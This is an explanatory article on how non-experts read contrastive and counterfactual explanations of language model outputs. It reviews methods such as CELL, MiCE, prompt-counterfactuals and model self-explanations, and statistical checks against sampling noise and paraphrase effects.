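# How non-experts read contrastive and counterfactual explanations of language model outputs

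## What these explanations are and what a reader has to do with them

A contrastive or counterfactual explanation of a language model's output accounts for one answer by showing what would have changed it. In the simplest case, a program replaces a word in the prompt, runs the model again and shows the two answers side by side. The approach comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Researchers first applied it to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and later to the free text that large language models write. It was appealing partly because philosophers and psychologists had argued that people explain things to one another by drawing contrasts, so explanations in this form ought to suit readers with no technical training.

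IBM's *CELL Quick Start*, the introductory documentation for a program that generates such explanations, contains a short example. The prompt is "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and the model answers "Airline". The program replaces "way" with "price", and the model answers "$1,099". This word-substitution explanation consists of only the two prompts, the two answers and a note of the edit. IBM says the new answer contradicts the old one, based on the output of an automatic contradiction classifier. The answers don't conflict in the ordinary sense, since they respond to different questions, and the reader has to work out what the pair explains.

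A reader can interpret the pair in two ways. As a contrastive explanation, it explains why the model gave one output instead of another. The model gave "Airline" rather than "$1,099" because the prompt asked for a way of travelling. The question stays fixed, and the reader compares the answer it received with another it might have received. Philosophers call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. As a counterfactual explanation, the same pair shows how the input would have to differ for the output to differ. If the prompt had contained "price", the model would have produced a dollar figure. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, warns that some authors use "counterfactual" both for a different outcome, which is the foil, and for a different cause, which is the sense that matters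 for causal explanation.

The counterfactual is complete as printed, but the contrastive reading also needs a "because". The pair contains only an edit, so the reader has to work out the "because" from that.

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) deliberately combine contrastive and counterfactual explanations. They define a contrastive explanation as an answer to "Why p and not q?" and produce one by editing the input until the model outputs q. The choice of q changes the explanation. For example, if the question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer", the words "not in use" explain why the answer is not "on the bed", while the word "clean" explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper".

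That method takes its foil from a fixed list of answers, which a chatbot doesn't have. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024), which introduced the method behind the New York example, therefore uses a scoring function to decide which new answers count as a contrast. The function might measure whether a new answer contradicts the original, or whether a separate model rates it as less helpful. The foil is whichever qualifying answer the search finds.

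### Why researchers expected contrast to suit lay readers

Miller relies most here on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, proposed in 1990, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of two patients. Smith has paresis, which syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If both men had it, the syphilis still caused Smith's illness but no longer explains the contrast. Lipton uses the case where both were infected to argue against the philosopher David Lewis, who had asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test even when Jones was infected too, because it could never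 have given Jones paresis.

An explanation that has to cover only a difference can be short, which matters for lay readers. Miller takes this point from Lipton and illustrates it with a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A full explanation of why the program labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cite every feature that counted, but an explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" only has to cite the animal's six legs.

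Lipton also compares contrastive explanation with a controlled experiment, in which two cases agree in everything but one circumstance. He argues that people would ideally compare an instance "with itself", such as Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without the disease. Nobody can observe the second Smith, so Jones stands in for him. Language models allow a much closer comparison, because an experimenter can give the same model the same prompt with one word changed. The experimenter also changes the cause and observes the effect, which avoids the vagueness Lipton finds in asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. This is a strong argument for using word substitution in research, but a weaker one for showing the result to a lay reader, who did not design the experiment and sees only one run of it.

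Miller extended the argument to AI. After surveying more than 250 publications, he concluded that people mainly ask why an event happened instead of something they had expected, and he argued that a layperson would find contrastive explanations "more intuitive and more valuable". The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is about people explaining things to people. In one experiment he describes, by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, participants who explained why robots belonged to a category listed fewer features than participants who described the robots, and picked out the features that set the categories apart. This bears on how people produce explanations, and only indirectly on how they read one produced by a search algorithm. Philosophers also disagree about whether every why-question implies a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also reports, hold that people often ask plain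 questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind.

Miller's account also requires the foil to be the one the asker had in mind, a condition that word-substitution explanations do not automatically meet. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but it does not help someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to turn it on. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) questions whether existing methods correctly anticipate where people and models disagree, and proposes a foil that presents the reader's own reasoning. A traveller puzzled by the answer "Airline" may well have expected "by train", but is very unlikely to have expected "$1,099".

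### Explaining with a counterfactual and testing with one

Researchers use counterfactuals both as explanations and as test questions. An explanation shows the person the edited prompt and the model's answer to it, while a test question shows only the edited prompt and asks the person to predict the answer. Someone who understood why the model answered "Airline" should have some idea of what it would answer if Los Angeles were changed to Newark. The test can follow any kind of explanation, such as highlighted words or a self-explanation (the model's own written account of why it answered as it did), or no explanation at all.

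A study may report that people did badly on counterfactual questions even though none of them read a counterfactual explanation. If a study uses counterfactuals both as explanations and as test questions, the test needs different edits from the explanations, or participants can pass by remembering what they read.

The test measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output, with or without an explanation. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) also describes a stricter sense of the word, in which a person can simulate the decision process of the entire model. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so experiments measure only how well people predict its answers.

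Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output, and it does not depend on the reader. Sokol and Flach warn that methods which explain a finished model from the outside can produce unfaithful explanations. A reader may still predict well from an unfaithful explanation if the false reason happens to correlate with the real one, and may be unable to use a faithful explanation.

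### Four conclusions from one pair

A pair from Luss and colleagues is more informative for a reader than the New York example. They asked Llama 2, an early chat model from Meta, what tips poor people can give to rich people "so they don't go broke". The model advised wealthy individuals to live below their means, diversify their investments and take a long-term view. When the prompt had "other people" instead of "rich people", the model advised putting needs before wants, making a budget and building an emergency fund.

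The most cautious conclusion is that the word mattered here, because this prompt drew investment advice and the edited prompt drew household advice. *ICX360* (2025), which presents the toolkit that now includes CELL, gives an interpretation of such pairs that is about as narrow. It says that changing the original prompt in the way shown would have produced a response with more or less of some property, such as being preferable. Even the cautious conclusion requires a small assumption, that the word made the difference, because the same edit also changed "can give" to "can share with".

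Sokol and Flach call a person's understanding sound when it is accurate for a particular case, and complete when it holds across cases. One pair can give a sound understanding of one exchange, but a complete understanding would take many prompts. Readers may not wait for more prompts, and can easily conclude from one pair that the word matters in general, so that Llama 2 talks about investments whenever a prompt mentions the rich. Miller reports an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which participants learned to sort items into categories, some of them explaining the categories as they went. Those who explained did better on items that fitted the pattern and worse on the exceptions. The parallel is loose because they were composing explanations rather than reading them, but they showed the same tendency to generalize.

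A reader may instead conclude that the model holds an attitude, such as admiring the wealthy or assuming that everyone else has nothing to invest. Miller's survey gives two reasons to expect this. People assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and they prefer to explain things by their inherent features rather than their history. For example, people asked why they find spiders frightening mention the legs sooner than a parent's fear of spiders, because they can see the legs. Readers can likewise see a chatbot's apparent character but not its training. Another pair published by Luss and colleagues makes this kind of mistake easy. When asked for the best part about its life, Llama 2 replied that its greatest joy was watching its children grow. When asked for the most interesting thing about its life, it replied that it was just an AI and had no life. Someone who sees those answers together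 could decide that the model lies when it is convenient.

A reader might also conclude that the model's outputs are true of the world. They might believe that rich people go broke because they fail to diversify and other people because they spend on things they do not need, or, from the first example, that a ticket to Los Angeles costs $1,099. The edit tested only how the model responds to a word, not whether its claims about money or air fares are true.

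The pair provides evidence for only one of these four conclusions, the one about this prompt. The others require something from outside the pair, and readers have an understandable reason to supply it. Hilton (1991) treats explanation as a part of conversation, in which explanations should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. When a person explains something by pointing to one word, the listener can fairly assume that the speaker chose a word worth knowing about. CELL, however, chose the word because the new answer's score passed a threshold. Even a careful reader who applies ordinary conversational habits to the pair will therefore probably take more from it than it contains.

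### Who the readers are and what studies measure

A non-expert, or lay reader, is a person without training in machine learning. Where a study draws that line matters because, according to Sokol and Flach, understanding an explanation depends on the reader's background knowledge. CELL was not designed with lay readers in mind. The project page of *ICX360* recommends the toolkit to researchers and practitioners. Luss and colleagues assessed their method with measures that don't require a human reader: the size of the edits, the flip rate (the share of edited prompts on which the answer changed in the intended way), the number of calls to the model, and the helpfulness of the answers as scored by another model.

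Studies that do involve readers measure four outcomes. The first is prediction, the test already described, in which participants see a new prompt and state what the model will answer. The second is comprehension, or whether participants understand the explanation, for instance which word made the difference and how widely that finding applies. Sokol and Flach separate a functional understanding, such as knowing that the switch turns on the light, from a structural one, which includes knowing the circuit. A before-and-after pair offers functional understanding at best, so a comprehension question about the model's inner workings tests readers on information they were not given.

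Experimenters measure satisfaction by asking participants whether an explanation was clear, useful or convincing. Satisfaction is the outcome that is easiest to misinterpret. Miller points out that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a persuasive account may work better than the true cause. People can therefore rate an explanation highly without learning anything from it. Sokol and Flach want evaluations to focus on what the intended audience comes to understand.

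The remaining outcome, detection of problems, is whether a person notices that the model's behaviour is wrong, biased or harmful. In an example from Luss and colleagues, a chatbot answers questions about a company's conduct policy. An employee's manager wants a presentation made on the employee's personal laptop. Asked whether the employee should register the laptop for business use, the chatbot says yes, the policy requires it. Asked whether the employee would allow the laptop to be used for company business, it says no, the policy rules out personal devices. Luss and colleagues call the second answer misleading because it leaves out the option of registering. A reader can see that the two answers conflict, but has to know the policy to tell which one is at fault. A participant who could predict both answers correctly might still see nothing wrong with either.

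## How word-substitution explanations are produced

Researchers first produced these explanations for classifiers, where the task is comparatively simple. For their 2020 method, MiCE, Ross and colleagues trained a language model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a chosen label, such as "positive" for a film review. To explain a new prediction, MiCE blanks out the words that most affect the classifier's score and has the trained model refill them to fit the opposite label. It varies how much text it blanks out until it finds a small edit that changes the prediction. It found such an edit for 91.5% to 100% of texts in three tasks, changing between 17% and 33% of the words on average. One edit turned a positive prediction negative by changing a review's "7/10" to "4/10" while leaving the praise unchanged, which suggested that the classifier relied on the rating. On 76 reviews that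 people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Ross and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the edits.

A chatbot's answer has no label to reverse, and almost any edit to the prompt will change some words in the answer. The answer may also change when the prompt stays the same, since language models usually generate words partly at random.

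Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored the sentiment of each story with a classifier. The stories were often negative, but some were positive even with "horrible" in the prompt, so it would be wrong to tell a reader that removing the word turns the story from negative to positive. The researchers also note that older counterfactual methods mostly treat an input as an unordered collection of features, although word order matters in a prompt, and that the explanation depends on what the program puts in place of the words it removes.

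### Searching for a contrast with CELL

CELL, the IBM method behind the New York example, uses its scoring function as a constraint on a search. Write *x*₀ for the original prompt, *x* for an edited prompt and LLM(*x*) for the model's answer to it. Luss and colleagues define the explanation as the solution to this problem:

minimize *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, LLM(*x*₀), LLM(*x*)) ≥ *δ*

Here *f* measures how far the edited prompt is from the original, *g* scores how strongly the new answer contrasts with the old one, and *δ* is the minimum score required. The program looks for the smallest edit that reaches this minimum. In the paper's experiments, *f* counts how many times the program has blanked out and refilled a piece of the prompt. The count doesn't depend on meaning, so replacing "way" with "price" is as small an edit as replacing it with "route".

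The search goes through these steps:

1. The program splits the prompt into pieces of one, two or three consecutive words.
2. It blanks out a piece, and a separate language model fills the gap with words that suit the rest of the sentence.
3. It sends the edited prompt to the model under study and collects the answer.
4. It scores the new answer against the original one.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the program stops and shows the pair. If not, it makes further edits, concentrating on the prompts that have scored best so far.

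The filling model receives no information about the contrast, unlike the editor in MiCE, which works towards a target label. It proposes words that fit the sentence, and the method then uses the score to choose among the results. This helps to explain the odd choice of "price" in the New York example. The word makes a natural question, and the dollar figure given in response happened to score as a contradiction of "Airline". The filling model can also insert more or fewer words than it replaces. In one published example, CELL shortened "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism", and Llama 3.1, a successor to Llama 2, then contradicted its first answer.

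Luss and colleagues describe two versions of the search. The simpler one tries every piece of the prompt, keeps the best edit and starts again on the remaining pieces. With *n* pieces this can take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calls to the model, which is 55 for a prompt of ten words but more than 45,000 for a document of 300 words. The main version therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of calls. It uses some of them for new edits of the original prompt and some for further edits of prompts it has already changed, then repeatedly drops the weaker candidates and samples more heavily around the rest. According to the published pseudocode, it returns the best pair found within the limit, even if the score is still below the threshold. A reader who saw such a pair without its score could not tell that the search had failed.

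Luss and colleagues used two main scores for short prompts. For the preference score, a model trained to predict how helpful people will find an answer rates the original answer and the new one. The program converts the ratings to probabilities and takes the difference, so if the original gets 0.7 and the new answer 0.3, the score is 0.4. For the contradiction score, a classifier estimates the probability that the new answer contradicts the original. The program then subtracts a baseline, the classifier's estimate that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero.

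The method was tested on 500 prompts that raise moral questions, with two sizes of Llama 3.1. Across both models and both versions of the search, the flip rate ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for preference and from 0.54 to 0.79 for contradiction.

| Size of the pieces | Flip rate, preference | Words changed | Flip rate, contradiction | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 89% | 16% | 58% | 19% |
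| Two words | 95% | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| Three words | 95% | 29% | 68% | 32% |

A flip rate of 95% means that the search found a qualifying edit for 95% of prompts. The search may have discarded many edits that did nothing, so the rate is not the share of edits that changed the answer. A one-word swap is also the simplest case. Even when the program edited one word at a time, it changed 16% to 19% of the words in a prompt on average, or nearly two words in a prompt of ten. When it searched for contradictions this way, it found none for 42% of prompts.

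The high rate for preference is less impressive than it looks, because an edit can make an answer less helpful simply by making the model answer a different question. Luss and colleagues point this out in one of their examples and add that it is often possible in simple question-and-answer exchanges. Such a pair meets the formal requirement but tells the reader little more than that the model answers what it is asked.

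CELL did much better than simply prompting a model for an edit. Luss and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to change the prompt as little as possible so that it would draw a contradictory answer, then ran the edited prompt. The new answer contradicted the original for 12% to 15% of these edits, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers. But the comparison favored CELL, which could try many edits and keep the best, guided by a contradiction classifier of the same type as the one used to score the results. The prompted model had one attempt and no feedback.

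Another language model, Prometheus 2, judged which edited prompt was closer in meaning to the original. It chose CELL's in 51% to 61% of cases and the prompted model's in 36% to 48%. Luss and colleagues used this judge instead of human readers, partly because human evaluations are expensive. They also argue that the prediction test used for classifiers does not work for language models, because people cannot predict a language model's response. People cannot predict the exact wording, but CELL reduces each answer to a score for a property such as contradiction, and a person could try to predict whether the new answer would have that property.

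CELL can also edit earlier parts of a conversation. In one example, a user says that a roommate is harming themself, and the assistant treats it as an emergency. When CELL changes the assistant's previous turn, the next reply becomes less urgent. Such an edit may help a developer improve the assistant, but it is less useful to the user, who did not write the words that changed.

*ICX360*, the toolkit that now contains CELL, also offers two methods that show which parts of a prompt mattered most without giving the reader a second prompt and answer. Contrastive saliency maps highlight the words that favour one output over another, and they too leave the text unchanged.

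### Explaining many runs instead of one

Goethals and colleagues deal with randomness by explaining how often a model's answers have some characteristic, such as being toxic or leaning politically to one side. A classifier checks each answer for the characteristic, so the model and the classifier together work like the older systems, taking in a prompt and returning a score.

Suppose that *k* runs of a prompt *S* produce the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, and that the classifier *C* gives each answer a score. One way to summarize them is the average:

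*s*(*S*) = [*C*(*y*₁) + … + *C*(*y*ₖ)] / *k*

If the classifier gives 1 to answers with the characteristic and 0 to the rest, *s*(*S*) estimates the probability that an answer to the prompt has the characteristic. A set of words is a prompt-counterfactual explanation if *s* is above a chosen threshold for the full prompt and falls below it when the program hides those words. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that hiding only some of its words would not bring *s* below the threshold. An irreducible set need not be the smallest possible edit, and one prompt can have several irreducible explanations of different lengths.

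The program hides a word by replacing it with underscores. The underscores indicate to the model that something is missing without adding a new word to the prompt. This avoids an ambiguity in CELL's pairs, where a reader cannot tell whether the answer changed because "way" was removed or because "price" was added. However, people do not normally send a chatbot prompts with underscores in them, and the explanation does not show how another word would have affected the answer.

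One published example uses the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Goethals and colleagues had two small language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, each continue it into a news article ten times. A classifier trained to recognize political slant labelled eight of each model's ten articles as right-leaning, above the threshold of five. The program then hid each of the headline's ten words in turn and generated ten more articles each time, bringing the total to 110 articles per model. Next, it tried combinations of the words that had not been sufficient alone, starting with the smallest combinations, and stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

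For Llama, hiding "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning articles from eight to three. Hiding "accusation" and "after" together also reduced it to three, though hiding either word alone was not enough. Stated carefully, the first explanation is that if "RFK" had been hidden from Llama, fewer than half of its articles would have been classified as right-leaning. For OLMo, the count fell to zero when the program hid "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation", and to one when it hid "challenges" or "to".

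By the definition, "to" explains OLMo's articles just as well as "Trump" does. A lay reader who saw only the result for "Trump" might conclude that the model associates his name with conservative writing, while one who saw only the result for "to" would probably be baffled. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that many of their explanations involve words with no obvious connection to bias, and suggest that these are the more important ones because nobody would guess them from the prompt. Some may reflect an oddity of the model or the effect of breaking up a sentence, and with only ten runs per word, some may be due to chance.

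The threshold and the way of summarizing the runs also affect the explanation. In the dog story, hiding "horrible" raises the average sentiment above zero, so the word explains why the average was negative, although many stories remain negative without it. If the question had been why very negative stories occur more than rarely, the program might have returned a different explanation or none. For toxic output, which most prompts never produce, Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs and a threshold of five. Readers therefore need to know the question and the threshold as well as the word.

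They also checked whether the explanations hold beyond the headlines they came from. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use in the prompts, and selected 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for headlines chosen at random. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the words matter as a group. It is less clear that changing those particular words caused the drop, because they did not test the effect of replacing other words with synonyms.

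Their study of sentiment in longer prompts, where the program hides whole sentences, does include such a comparison. The average negative-sentiment score fell from 0.39 for the original prompts to 0.28 when they paraphrased the sentences named in the explanations, and to 0.31 when they paraphrased the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Rewording alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although the comparison slightly understates the value of the explanations because about a third of the random choices included a sentence that an explanation had named.

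If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt, the program will find no explanation, because hiding words will not bring the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues note that a developer can learn from this result, since it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording. An ordinary user could take the lack of an explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong. The research involved no human readers. It presents the explanations mainly as a tool for developers and managers, and it calls for user studies.

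### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

The easiest way to get a counterfactual explanation is to ask the model for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has predicted a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk. The model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the blood pressure had been 110.

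This reply is a self-explanation, in which the model only predicts how it would have answered the edited case, and it can be wrong. In the pairs described so far, such as CELL's, the model did answer the edited prompt. To check the prediction, researchers give the edited case to the same model in a new conversation, where its earlier answer cannot influence it. They call the counterfactual valid if the model gives the answer it predicted.

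In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) studied how often models pass this check. According to Mayne and colleagues, this and other earlier work found that the counterfactuals were typically valid.

Their own study asked whether valid counterfactuals are also minimal. An unnecessarily large change may alter the prediction without showing the reader the point at which the prediction switches. Finding the smallest sufficient edit is practically impossible in ordinary text, so they used simple tables of data and put each row into words. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of a few features, between 1,600 and 1,920 rows or slightly more, so they could record a model's prediction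 for every case and calculate the smallest sufficient change exactly.

One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. When asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually far from minimal. On the income task, an average of 97.14% were valid. Across all tasks, only 2.89% matched the smallest sufficient change. Counterfactuals from the reasoning model o3 were always valid, but on house prices they overshot the necessary change by an average of 42% of the data's full range. Asked to describe a house it would value above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest in the dataset in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, an answer from which a homeowner would learn almost nothing.

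When the instructions asked for the smallest possible change, the models erred in the other direction, and most of their edits were too small to change the prediction. Average validity on the income task fell to 36.30%, and exact matches across all tasks rose only to 14.9%. This error is more serious for a lay reader because a small, specific change sounds informative. In the medical example, a patient might work towards a blood pressure at which the model would still predict high risk.

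Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause of these failures. The models' predictions were fairly stable. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every version. Difficulty measuring distance could not explain the stronger models' failures either, since o3 always identified the closest of four alternatives in a separate test. The most revealing evidence came from 30 written reasoning traces by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The traces compared possible edits correctly, but they attributed the prediction to some other system and included no attempt to predict the model's own output. Explicit instructions to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. No human readers took part in this study.

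A later study reports better results for larger models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse the classification, and then classified the edited version. For film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 20% to 89% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. Each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

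The prompts in this study also asked for minimal edits, so the high flip rates seem to conflict with the 36% that Mayne and colleagues found. The difference probably lies in the tasks. One of the sample prompts in Kalyvas and colleagues changes a review that calls a film dull and predictable into one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. The edit leaves most of the text unchanged, but it goes well beyond making the review slightly positive. On the income data, a small edit has to land close to the point where the prediction changes. Larger models may therefore be good at finding the words that matter but not at estimating how much change is enough. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

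Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. In one condition, the model first listed the words responsible for its classification and then edited only those. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, the edited words matched those that human annotators had marked as evidence more closely than they did with two other prompts. However, the flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in only 11 combinations and lower in the other nine, including all six with the three largest Qwen models. Edits to the words that a person would have chosen are likely to seem convincing, but here they were sometimes a poorer guide to what the model would do. The study took its annotations from existing datasets and did not test any readers.

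Mayne and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards them for doing it well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training meant to provide that incentive, using examples from investigations into why a model behaved as it did. The model learns to predict the results of counterfactual experiments. In a separate version, it learns to state the causes of its behaviour and describe experiments that demonstrate them. A person who receives such an explanation would have a specific claim that they could check by running the experiment or having someone else run it.

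## What one before-and-after pair can show

Anyone with access to a chatbot can check a counterfactual by running both prompts and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the specific edit may not be the reason, because rewording a prompt can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead kept the original gender and had one sentence of each question reworded, the model changed its answer to 14.1%.

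A single flipped answer is poor evidence that gender was the reason for the change. Someone who saw one of the 137 gender pairs would have a vivid example of a model diagnosing a man and a woman differently, but rewording changed nearly as many answers, and chance could easily account for the gap between the two rates (*p* = 0.27). Gender may still have mattered in some cases, because the two edits may have flipped different questions.

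In a version with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, swapping the gender flipped 7.4% of answers (about 68 questions) and paraphrasing flipped 6.0% (about 55), a difference that chance would not often produce (*p* = 0.038). Gender probably had some effect of its own on this model, but a much smaller one than someone would infer from the 68 flips alone.

### Two runs of the same prompt

Randomness in a model's answers can also produce a change that looks like the effect of an edit. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time, and someone sends it the identical prompt twice. The chance that it refuses once and complies once is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If a program made an edit to the prompt that had no effect, the answers before and after the edit would therefore still differ 42% of the time.

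Real models' decisions do vary like this on some requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew more than one kind of decision (refusal, partial help or full compliance). One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Most requests were far more stable, so the 42% in the illustration describes a borderline case.

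A temperature of zero makes the model always choose the most probable next word, which should remove the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that running "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical up to his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The post traces the variation to how busy the server was. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, occasionally enough to change which word the model chooses.

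Recent large models also vary between runs, especially on open-ended tasks. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (*Same Feedback, Different Answer*, 2026) repeatedly gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked it to list the main themes. On average, only about a quarter of the themes in one list matched those in another. They were comparing the model with their own product and matched themes automatically by name, but the product kept its advantage under stricter and looser matching.

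The remedy is to run both prompts many times, as Goethals and colleagues do. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for any edit:

1. Run each prompt the same number of times.
2. Measure how similar the original prompt's answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the edited prompt's answers.
3. Calculate how far these two sets of similarities differ.
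4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, repeat the calculation, and do this many times.

If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The same reasoning works for refusals. Suppose the model refuses the original prompt in three of ten runs and the edited prompt in eight of ten. Randomly shuffling those 20 answers between the two prompts would produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about 3.5% of the time. If the test finds no difference, the answers could still differ in a way that the chosen measure of similarity doesn't capture.

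### What an edit changes besides the attribute

Repeated runs can show that the edited prompt produces different answers, but not that the intended attribute caused the difference. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude selected genes from scientific data. In a stability test, each model's selections were identical across runs, yet small changes in wording often changed them substantially.

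In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation by giving four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and running every wording five times. On one set of questions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time between two runs of the same wording and 17.2% of the time between two different wordings. Rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of its questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

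Yang and colleagues explain the problem with an idea from research on cause and effect, the compound treatment. An experimenter can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing the words that express it, so each edit combines the attribute with a particular wording. The prompt might say "patient gender: female", or it might use "she" throughout. If the two versions affect the model differently, the patient's gender has no single effect on the output. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes which words appear together and how common they are, and the model may react to any of these changes.

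Anyone can see which words changed between the two prompts and, with enough runs, measure how the change affected the answers. Conclusions about what those words stand for are harder to draw, as when a reader goes from "the prompt with 'she' got a different diagnosis" to "the model treats women differently".

One way to support that further step is to express the attribute in several ways and see whether the effect persists. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much the answers change after an edit of the same size that keeps the meaning the same.

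### A paraphrase baseline of matching size

The size of the edit matters because models react more to larger ones. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of medical cases were paraphrased, and 14% when 60% were. An edit would therefore look harmless next to a much larger one, such as a one-word gender swap next to a thorough rewrite, and alarming next to a much smaller one.

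To prevent this, they calculate the share of tokens that the edit under study changes, then instruct another language model to paraphrase the original so that the same share changes. The model has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. In one case, a 28-year-old woman reports a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the matching paraphrase also changes one, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

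Each case then has an original prompt *p*, an edited prompt *p*′ and a paraphrase *p*″. If *d* measures how far the model's answer probabilities move between two prompts, the excess effect of the edit in case *i* is:

Δᵢ = *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ′) − *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ″)

The researchers use a statistical test to check whether Δ is above zero on average. For flip rates, which describe a whole set of cases, they resample the cases 1,000 times and count how often the edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

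They applied this method to a published finding about bias. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had rewritten 100 patient cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding hesitant phrases, or adding "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The models' decisions were less consistent across versions than the students', and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

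Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline, covering two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three decisions and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant, all involving colorful language and the smaller model. Colorful language flipped that model's decisions about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any decision.

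This undermines the claim that the models were responding to gender in particular, but it doesn't show whether the models are less steady than clinicians, because Yang and colleagues did not give the paraphrases to any clinicians. They also did not retest the other two models, and with 100 cases they could have missed a small effect. If some paraphrases accidentally changed the medical meaning, the baseline was too high, which would hide real effects.

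Swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" tested whether the method can detect an effect at all. The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, far above the baseline.

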